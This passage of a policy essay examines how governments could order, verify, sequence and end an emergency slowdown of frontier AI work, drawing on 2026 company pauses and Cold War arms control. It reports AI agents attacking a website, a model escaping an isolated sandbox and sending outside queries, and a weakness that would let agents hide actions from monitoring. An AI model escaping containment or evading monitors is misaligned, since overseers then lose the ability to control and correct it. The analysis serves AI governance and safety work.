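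Automatic breakers would act without waiting for people to consult and decide, which may be necessary if an incident moves faster than people can meet. But Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, and officials may not know at first which kind of incident they have. In July, outside investigators took weeks to suggest why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. A prepared first step should therefore work for both kinds of incident, as disconnecting the agents would.

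### What rehearsals can reveal

Governments have started to practise responding to AI incidents. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA ran what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise for AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from government and industry talked through an invented crisis without touching real systems. The World Internet Conference suggests learning from public health, where the WHO's Polaris II exercise in April 2026 tested how several countries shared information and moved staff.

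An exercise can show which step is slow. Organisers could present each side with an invented intrusion and record when somebody noticed it, when a developer identified its agents, when the other government acknowledged the warning and when an order was ready to sign. They should give the two sides different and incomplete evidence, since agreement is too easy when everybody reads the same briefing. They should also test what happens when the responsible official is asleep or a company asks for proof that an order is genuine. In 2019, months before COVID-19 appeared, an American pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion showed that officials were confused about which agency was in charge.

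Weaknesses found in an exercise may go unfixed. Britain's Exercise Cygnus found in 2016 that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, but much of what it recommended had still not been done by 2020. Participants could agree before an exercise to publish at least the timings and to repeat any step that failed.

Simple tests of the line should be frequent. If an AI channel passed twelve monthly tests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A year of successful weekly tests would reduce that limit to under 6 percent. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour. Even hourly tests show only that the equipment works and that someone is at the desk, not whether a leader will take a call after an attack.

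Each side should announce large exercises to the other. In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how close the episode came to disaster. If one country suddenly disconnected its data centres as an exercise, the other could mistake this for preparation for a cyberattack, so announcing such exercises would be a sensible early use of the channel.

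## What would be slowed and how it would be checked

A slowdown of several weeks is harder to order than disconnecting test agents for a day, because the order has to specify which work stops, and developers do several kinds of work on the same chips. In pre-training, they train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data. In post-training, they refine it, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. Inference means running the trained model, either for customers or for the developer's own researchers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on training, inference and post-training as separate powers that authorities may need, and adds that they may also have to restrict research on algorithms.

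### Five measures and how quickly they work

The times in this table are rough estimates for a government that already has the legal power to give the order.

| Measure | How soon it takes effect | What keeps improving anyway | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop named training runs | Hours | Other models, algorithms, and the ways people use existing models | Idle chips and later releases |
| Suspend AI agents in AI research | Hours to days | Training already under way, and whatever people can do unaided | Slower research of every kind, including safety research |
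| Restrict tool use or deployment | Hours inside a company, days or weeks for customers | Models still in training | Lost revenue and disrupted users |
| Cap training compute | Days to order, weeks or months to check | Algorithms, data, and results from longer inference | Small at first, then larger as planned runs outgrow the cap |
| Stop making training-capable chips | Years | Everything that existing chips can do | Converting chip production, and less computing power for science |

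Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can stop a run and later continue from the last copy. The direct cost of a short stop is modest. In an interview with the science magazine Nautilus, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimated that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If such chips rent for $3 an hour, a three-week stop on 100,000 of them would cost about $150 million if they sat idle, and less if the developer used them to serve customers. The stop would lengthen a run like Astra's by 11 to 17 percent. A developer could evade an order that named only particular runs by starting a similar run under another name. The order should therefore also cover new runs of the same size or purpose.

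Suspending the use of AI agents in research matters most if the emergency is the automation of research. By the simple formula used earlier, a laboratory where AI does half the work would fall to half its speed, and one where AI does 90 percent would fall to a tenth. But safety researchers use the same agents, so their work would also slow when governments most wanted answers from it.

A developer can cut its own models off from the internet within hours. Cutting off customers takes longer, because hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the models, and a government would probably want to give notice and exempt some customers. Training could continue throughout, so this measure suits a loss of control, or a newly discovered weapons capability in a released model, better than it suits a race to automate research.

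A cap on training compute does little in a short slowdown. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that rate, holding runs at their present size for three weeks would prevent only about 8 percent growth. A cap matters more over years, but developers can also improve results by running a finished model for longer on each question. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes this as a possible problem for rules based on training compute.

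AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler approach for the first weeks: requiring companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. A single order would stop both training and the companies' internal research agents without interrupting customers' service or the companies' income. However, an outsider cannot easily tell inference from training.

### What companies stopped in 2026

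The company pauses of 2026 are the best available evidence of how quickly a developer can stop, although none stopped all frontier work.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July intrusion | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet | Work that OpenAI had cleared case by case | Some of it was still paused on 18 August |
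| OpenAI, disclosed on 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and testing | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | That run | Smaller-scale training and testing | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic, disclosed on 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments and outside cyber evaluations | Lower-risk environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training with tools on its most capable models, and internal inference | Tests in which AI agents tried to escape | 11 days |

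According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped the riskiest kind of inference immediately after the July incident, then restored a limited way to run code and reviewed each workload separately. It moved safety research to the more secure systems first. It reports great cost and delay to its research, and its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the inference it monitors. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

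Anthropic's pause was narrower, covering its riskier training environments. In mid-August the company said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It disclosed the pause of the training environments about two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The two statements are compatible, because a company can suspend some of a model's training tasks without suspending work on the model.

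OpenAI's September pause gives the best timings for stopping a training run. On 20 September, a model in training escaped through a gap in an environment that was meant to be isolated and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Stopping it by hand then took more than two hours. OpenAI's August rules had required staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was false. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient.

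Two hours is fast enough for an international slowdown, but perhaps too slow to stop an agent that is copying itself to other computers. The failure of the automatic stop is more worrying, because OpenAI had spent much of the summer improving these controls. An agreement should require developers to test their off switches regularly on real training runs.

Outsiders had trouble finding out when the pauses began and ended. OpenAI did not answer when Shepparton News reporters or their agency asked for the start date of the two-week pause. It announced the September pause on the 25th, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began by OpenAI's count, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.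 OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October. A foreign government relying on its public statements would have learned of the pause five days late and of its end 22 days late.

A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research came closest to outside confirmation. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

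Some dangerous work may also have to continue during a slowdown. While its training was paused, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. These tests were useful, but a developer could describe almost any agent experiment as a safety test. An agreement would need a short list of permitted tests, and each side would have to tell the other before starting one.

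### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a pause that would work through the supply of chips. Governments would stop production of chips that can train frontier models, and factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but restrict the operations that training needs. Three members of the group write in the newspaper Mint that states would phase out the older chips once enough of the new ones were available. They think such a pause could last a decade or more.

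Some inference-only chips would have a single approved model built into their circuits. Such chips already exist on a small scale. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites the Taalas HC1, which runs an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, far smaller than a frontier model, at up to 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to its maker. The paper also cites the chip company AMD's purchase of Taalas in August 2026. Today, a chip tied to one model loses much of its value when a better model appears. A long pause would remove this problem and make the chips a better investment.

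The proposal relies on large training runs being hard to hide and on very few companies being able to supply the equipment. A Dutch company makes the lithography machines, and one German company makes the precision mirrors inside them. Fithian points out that chip purchases also leave extensive records, since companies declare expensive equipment to claim tax deductions. By his estimate, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. To advance the frontier in secret, a country would have to divert an enormous number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else.

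This plan would do almost nothing in the first weeks of an emergency, because the chips already in data centres would still work. If those chips last five years and are evenly spread in age, then after production stopped, normal retirement would remove less than 2 percent of them a month, and 80 percent would remain after a year. Fithian accepts that governments would need another way to control existing chips in the meantime. A joint order to stop training, with inspections, could do this, and the two governments could then decide whether they wanted a pause long enough to justify converting the chip industry.

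How long the pause can last also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given model each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 3,000 in five years and 100 in ten. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Reaching Astra's present level also would not move the frontier forward. But the margin that makes cheating easy to detect today would shrink, so inspectors would eventually have to watch much smaller groups of chips.

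The researchers acknowledge that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists, and that governments would need a thorough census of existing chips. They suggest internationally supervised sites where scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research. A model built into a chip would also be hard to correct if someone found a dangerous flaw after thousands of copies were in use.

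### What a rival could check, and when

A government that stops its own companies will want to know quickly whether its rival has done the same.

| Time after the order | What a rival could check | What this would establish | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Statements and logs | What the developer says it has stopped | Agreed formats and a protected copy of the logs |
| Days | Power use and satellite images | Whether a known data centre is running | Readings from normal operation |
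| Weeks | Inspectors on site | How many chips there are and which jobs they run | Rights of access and trained inspectors |
| Months to years | Mechanisms in or beside the chips | What the chips are doing, with less exposure of secrets | Finished designs, secure chips and installation |

Logs could be detailed enough to be useful. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, say that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save records of their experiments and computing jobs. A developer could alter these records before handing them over. Developers could guard against this with little effort by sending the other government a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs every day, beginning in normal times. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the logs' contents, but it no longer matches if someone later changes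 them. It would not help with activity that was never logged, such as the agent actions that the METR and Redwood review found could be hidden.

Power use can show that a data centre has shut down. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts. A fall from that level to near zero would appear in the electricity company's records and probably in heat images from satellites. It is much harder to tell what a running data centre is doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify chip activity from power use if a state were trying to deceive the observer.

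Governments therefore face a trade-off in the first week. A complete shutdown is easy to check but takes AI services away from everyone who depends on them. Moving the same chips from training to inference is much less disruptive, but until inspectors arrived, a rival would largely have to trust that the switch had happened. One compromise would be to completely shut down the few sites that do mostly training and leave the others running.

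Choussat and Khoja argue that human inspectors could solve most of the problem without new technology. Under their proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They would have read-only access to logs, code and internal messages, and could question employees and examine the hardware. To catch automated research, they would first check the purpose of the jobs that used the most compute. They could also limit how long agents worked without supervision, and monitor how much compute the company used to run models internally.

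Scher and Thiergart agree that physical inspections could start at once if the host country gave access. Staffing is an obstacle, though, because keeping four inspectors on duty around the clock takes about 17 people working 40 hours a week, and covering ten sites would take about 170. They would need technical knowledge, some command of the other language, and legal protection while abroad. Assembling such a team in a crisis could easily take longer than the slowdown. Rules for access can be agreed in advance, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows a state to request a surprise inspection of another and requires the inspected state to give access to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. No state is known to have requested one, so this deadline is also untested.

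Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could have the company's own AI agents search its records for violations. This seems unwise when the emergency involves agents that evade their controls. Outside AI systems that the inspectors trust, which Choussat and Khoja also mention, would be a better choice.

Inspectors could also make large-scale training physically difficult. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips used for inference, such as answering users' questions, send out only text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. One full update to a model with a trillion parameters might take 2 terabytes. Over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second, sending it would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands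 of updates. The text from 128 chips would probably fit through the same link easily. But if engineers could compress the updates a thousandfold, each would take only about three minutes, so the limit would need regular review. Reinforcement learning is harder to block this way because much of it involves the model generating attempts, which looks like ordinary inference.

### What cannot be improvised

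Chip-level mechanisms could check more while exposing less information, but most do not exist yet. Servers around the world could verify a chip's rough location by how quickly it answers their signals, provided nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. Another design puts a tamper-proof processor beside each chip to save samples of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

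A checker could also repeat part of a declared job and see whether the results match. This would require a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets a demanding standard for such methods, requiring at least one of the following: tests that account for more than 95 percent of the computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or repeat calculations that cut the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01 percent. The essay reports no known prototype that reaches any of these levels, so governments should not expect to be able to verify inference-only use remotely if an emergency comes soon.

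*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes eleven mechanisms, including chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence, but says the hardware changes in particular are not ready. By contrast, if both governments agreed, they could improvise site visits, cameras, seals on equipment, interviews, power readings and rewards for whistleblowers within days or weeks.

A register of chips falls between the two groups. Officials could start one during a crisis from sales records and declarations, but even small errors would matter. If a country had two million advanced chips and the register missed 5 percent, the country could have 100,000 hidden chips, about the number Fithian gives for the Astra run. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.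 Both governments would have to start well before an emergency to find most of the gaps in the register. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and exchanging chip counts would be a reasonable first task.

### Inspectors and secrets

Inspection on this scale would expose commercial and military secrets. An inspector who can read a developer's code could pass on the methods behind its best models. A data centre may also serve the armed forces, and even a list of its computing jobs could show a rival what they are working on.

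Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already leaking. Employees change companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks, so they conclude that open inspection would change little. I find this only partly convincing. If theft were that easy, China would presumably have closed more of the remaining gap, and a thief who gets occasional pieces learns less than an inspector who is allowed to read everything. The United States would also give away more than it received as long as it was ahead.

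They also cite nuclear arms control, under which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors learned how many there were without seeing their design. This precedent supports counting chips, sealing machines and slowing connections more than it supports reading a company's code.

Narrower access would be enough for a short stop. If certain buildings must be switched off, inspectors need to see the power supply and the seals, not the models. If inference continues, they can check the cables between groups of chips while curtains or locked cabinets hide the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets a host cover sensitive equipment if it offers other evidence of compliance. For military sites, the two sides could at first exchange chip counts and power readings. That would leave a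 real gap in verification, but either side would be more likely to accept it than to let a rival's engineers into a military computing centre within a week.

Choussat and Khoja suggest that if one country refused all inspection, the other could slow its AI development through export controls or by sabotaging its chips, suppliers or training runs. Export controls take time to work. Sabotage during an AI emergency would be reckless, because the victim might take it for an attack by a runaway AI or the start of a war.

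### Who stops first

Neither government wants to stop first, because its rival could keep working until someone noticed. Stopping in small simultaneous steps reduces the risk. Suppose two countries have the same number of chips in training, and each needs two days to check on the other. They could stop everything at once, or divide the stop into equal steps and take each step only after checking the previous one. With steps, if one side cheats, the other loses only two days of work on the chips it stopped in the latest step. But the remaining chips keep training until their turn to stop.

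| Number of steps | Time for each check | Most an honest side can lose before it notices | Extra full-speed training on each side before everything stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days | 2 days of work | None |
| 2 | 2 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| 4 | 2 days | 12 hours | 3 days |
| 10 | 2 days | About 5 hours | 9 days |
| 4 | 12 hours | 3 hours | 18 hours |

Ten steps would protect well against cheating but allow nine more days of the training that both governments wanted to stop. Quicker checks reduce both the possible loss from cheating and the extra training. With a two-day check, a single simultaneous stop looks best in most emergencies, because losing two days matters little to a country that is seven months ahead. Stopping in steps is more useful if checking takes weeks, or if a government's lead is so small that it would otherwise refuse to stop. Licensed chips, once they exist, could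 make the stop simultaneous, because neither country's chips would run without a renewal from both governments.

A cheat with a small hidden data centre could not train a new frontier model in the interval, because a run like Astra's would take around seven to ten years on 5,000 chips at today's efficiency. Refining an existing model, or having AI agents search for better algorithms, needs fewer chips and could produce something useful within weeks.

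Secret work is most dangerous when AI already does much of the research. If AI made research five times as fast, three weeks of cheating would produce 15 weeks of ordinary progress, about half of a seven-month lead. *AI breakout time* adds that cheating takes less time if the pause begins when AI is more capable, because the existing models can help more in building their successors. Two governments that wait for a clearer danger before pausing may therefore find it harder to trust each other once they do.

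President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. That lead would also let the United States stop first for a few days while it waited for China. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who worked on the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that a time-limited American pause might encourage China to consider one. A reciprocity clause like the one described earlier would limit the risk of going first, because the stop would lapse unless China joined it.

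## Ending or extending a slowdown

A government deciding whether to stop its companies will also want to know when they can start again. Suppose a slowdown does the country 1 unit of harm a month and prevents 5 units of expected harm, all in the first month. A stop that is certain to end after a month is worthwhile. But if there is a 10 percent chance that nobody can agree to end it and it lasts five years, the expected harm from the slowdown rises to 6.9 units. The government should then refuse, as it should whenever it puts the chance of getting stuck above about 7 percent. With a right to leave on four months' notice, a stuck slowdown would last five months at most, and the expected harm would fall to 1.4 units, making the slowdown worthwhile again.

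A slowdown can also be too easy to end. If either side could leave after three days, both would bear the expense of interrupting their training runs, but investigators would have learned little by then.

### How earlier treaties end

Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none defines the conditions for ending the whole treaty because its goal has been met. They mostly set out how a state may leave when the goal has not been met.

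| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice for withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and many states do not accept it |
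| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |

In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. When North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it argued that only one day of the notice period remained. An AI agreement should avoid this ambiguity by specifying that any new notice starts the full notice period again.

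Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks the most likely example for AI would be a state outside the treaty having a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

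### Conditions for loosening

Finke assumes a cap on training compute that rises in steps. Each step has a relaxation condition, and a high enough cap amounts to ending the agreement. He judges possible conditions by four tests:

- *Accuracy*: the condition is met only when the danger has been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy its wording or somebody tries to keep the restrictions in place.
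- *Verifiability*: all parties can tell whether it has been met.
- *Sovereignty*: a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- *Precedent*: something similar has worked in earlier agreements.

| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
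| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later process sets | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. The high grade for the verifiability of "no AI-related incidents" seems generous, since Finke notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. One database he cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, so the parties would have to agree on a tolerable number. Someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could also cause an incident deliberately.

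Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown that much alarm, so negotiators would probably put sovereignty first.

Of the conditions for ending or extending a slowdown, only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, has high accuracy, but it is hard to put into treaty language. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to break an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its restrictions too early.

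Finke therefore recommends agreeing on the restrictions first and the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it.

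This is sensible for a long restriction, because nobody can yet specify what "safe enough" means. But the recommendation does not settle what happens if one party wants to extend the restriction and another wants to end it. As with the voting rules discussed earlier, the party the default favours could get its way, in this case by rejecting every proposed condition for five years. Negotiators would need to choose the default at the start, when neither side knows which of them it will favour.

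### The four-month notice period

Finke bases his four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a non-signatory that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The signatories would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period matches the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, although the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take twelve months.

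Training time roughly cancels out, because the signatories would still have to train a model after the notice period, and the outsider would have to train one after building its data centre. The notice period should therefore be no longer than the outsider's construction time, minus the time the signatories take to detect the construction. If construction takes four months and detection takes one, a four-month notice period is a month too long. Four months would also be too long if the outsider could rent or convert an existing data centre, or if the cap were so low that a much smaller site would be enough. If the signatories controlled chip sales well enough to detect a newcomer a year ahead, they could accept a longer period. If there were no plausible outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

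A notice period can also be too short. A state that had prepared in secret could give a week's notice and restart before its rival had reassembled its teams. Four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites.

The four-month notice period would outlast a slowdown of a few weeks. That seems acceptable if the end date is firm, since no outsider could catch up before then. Rivals instead need notice before training restarts. They could promise each other 72 hours' warning before resuming any covered training, and let inspectors stay until it resumes.

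### Ending a stop of a few weeks

| Way of ending | In a stop of a few weeks | In a restriction lasting years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Reassures both governments, but may come before investigators finish | Developers prepare for the date and lobby around it |
| Renewal by vote | Allows more time, but the leader in AI can let the stop lapse | Provides regular reviews, each of which reopens the bargaining |
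| Expert judgement | Works for narrow questions, such as whether a fault is fixed | Experts must judge the overall risk, and governments may disagree with them |
| Staged loosening | Low-risk work restarts first | The compute cap rises in steps, with tests in between |

A fixed expiry is the best starting point for an emergency measure because governments then need not fear getting stuck in it. Thirty days would be a reasonable first term. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune, but outside investigators needed several weeks to explain the July intrusion. The governments could allow one extension of up to thirty days if a joint technical team reported that the danger remained. Anything longer would need a new agreement.

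During the first week, once the technical team knew what kind of emergency it faced, it could write the conditions for easing the slowdown. After a loss of control, the developer might have to account for all its agents, identify the fault, and show that outsiders could not reproduce the escape. Other developers would check their own systems for the same fault, and those that found nothing could restart early.

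Someone other than the developer would have to confirm the result, because a rival government would probably not accept a restart that the developer decided on alone, as OpenAI did in October.

Automated AI research is much harder to fit into this scheme. Developers can repair a leaking test environment in a month, but self-accelerating research would be just as dangerous after a month's halt as before it. The thirty days would mainly be useful for negotiating a longer restriction, and if those talks failed, the race would resume where it had stopped.

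### What builds up during a pause

After a pause, AI development could resume from a more advanced point than where it stopped. Factories keep delivering chips during a pause, and researchers keep collecting data and devising better methods unless the order to pause also covers that work. Developers can use all of this at once when the restrictions end, so a pause may delay AI by much less time than the pause lasts.

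The size of this rebound depends on how long the pause lasts. The growth rates used earlier assume that available compute doubles every six months and that better algorithms halve the compute needed each year. At those rates, after a three-week pause, developers could start a training run that was in effect about 13 percent larger than before. After a year, the run could in effect be eight times as large, because developers would have four times the compute and each operation would achieve twice as much. A real pause would probably slow both trends, but a pause of years would still lead to a larger rebound than a pause of weeks.

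Staged loosening can spread out the jump. After a year's halt, governments could reopen training at the old compute limit and then raise it gradually. How long the limit would continue to hold developers back depends on how quickly it rises:

| The limit doubles every | Time until developers' available compute no longer exceeds it |
|---|---|
| Month | 2.4 months |
| 2 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 12 months |
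| 6 months | Never |

Raising a compute limit slowly gives testers more time to examine each generation of models before the next one. But if the limit rises no faster than the supply of compute, it will keep restricting development, and a government that agreed to a gradual exit could end up under a permanent restriction. Governments should therefore settle the schedule for raising the limit in the original agreement.

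Loosening the limits in stages doesn't cancel the effect of better training methods found during the halt. After a year's halt, the first models trained at the old compute limit would be equivalent to models trained with twice that compute before the halt. To avoid any jump, governments would have to reopen at half the old limit. Stages also don't help if a state leaves the agreement, because it can then use its whole stockpile immediately.

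Under a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council could limit the chip stockpile by capping annual production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. Scher and colleagues worry more about chip factories than about chips, since a state could build up its factories as a member, withdraw, and go on producing for years. Destroying existing chips would further slow a sudden breakout, but they are not convinced this would be worth losing the chips' legitimate uses.

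None of this is necessary for a three-week stop. A rebound of 13 percent is small, and safety researchers would also have used the time. The more immediate risk is that every developer restarts on the same day with the same unexamined fault. Staggering the restarts would reduce that risk.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The pause in nuclear testing, discussed earlier as a political commitment, also shows what can happen when rivals never settle how a pause ends. The United States suspended its tests on 31 October 1958, but the Soviet Union, which had been testing intensively for weeks, continued into November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, declared that this freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped. Strict enforcement would have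 ended the pause in its first week.

In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their one-year suspension of nuclear tests to 31 December, and the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing until another country did, Time reported. Secretary of State Christian Herter did not want to commit to another definite date. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records his view that officials should privately think of continuing "on a week-to-week basis". On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States considered itself free to test again but would give notice first, and that it would continue its weapons research in the meantime.

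The pause then lasted another twenty months, although the United States now promised only to give warning before it resumed testing. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Talks on a treaty stalled over inspections and collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. American military leaders were also pressing to resume testing.

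The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would end its pause in nuclear testing, and it tested a weapon on 1 September. It carried out 57 tests in the last four months of 1961, compared with 83 in the nine years before the pause. The rate rose partly because its laboratories had spent the pause preparing.

The United States resumed underground tests in September 1961 but did not begin its new atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. In an address published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said that laboratories could not stay on standby for years, because good scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never happen. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Some of the delay was political. Kennedy took months to decide and had to persuade Britain to let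 him use Christmas Island, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

An AI developer could restart quickly from a saved copy of its model if it had kept its team and chips together. Keeping them together is easy for three weeks but much harder for three years, so an informal, unverified pause is a more reasonable risk when it is short.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, a narrower agreement, replaced the moratorium. Signed on 5 August 1963 and in force from 10 October, it banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could largely detect from a distance. Underground tests continued because the two sides had never agreed on the inspections needed to check for them. The treaty has no end date but includes a withdrawal clause. American negotiators won Soviet agreement to that clause by giving up one that would have allowed peaceful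 nuclear explosions. The United States also set up a programme to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing, much the kind of standby that Kennedy had called impossible the year before.
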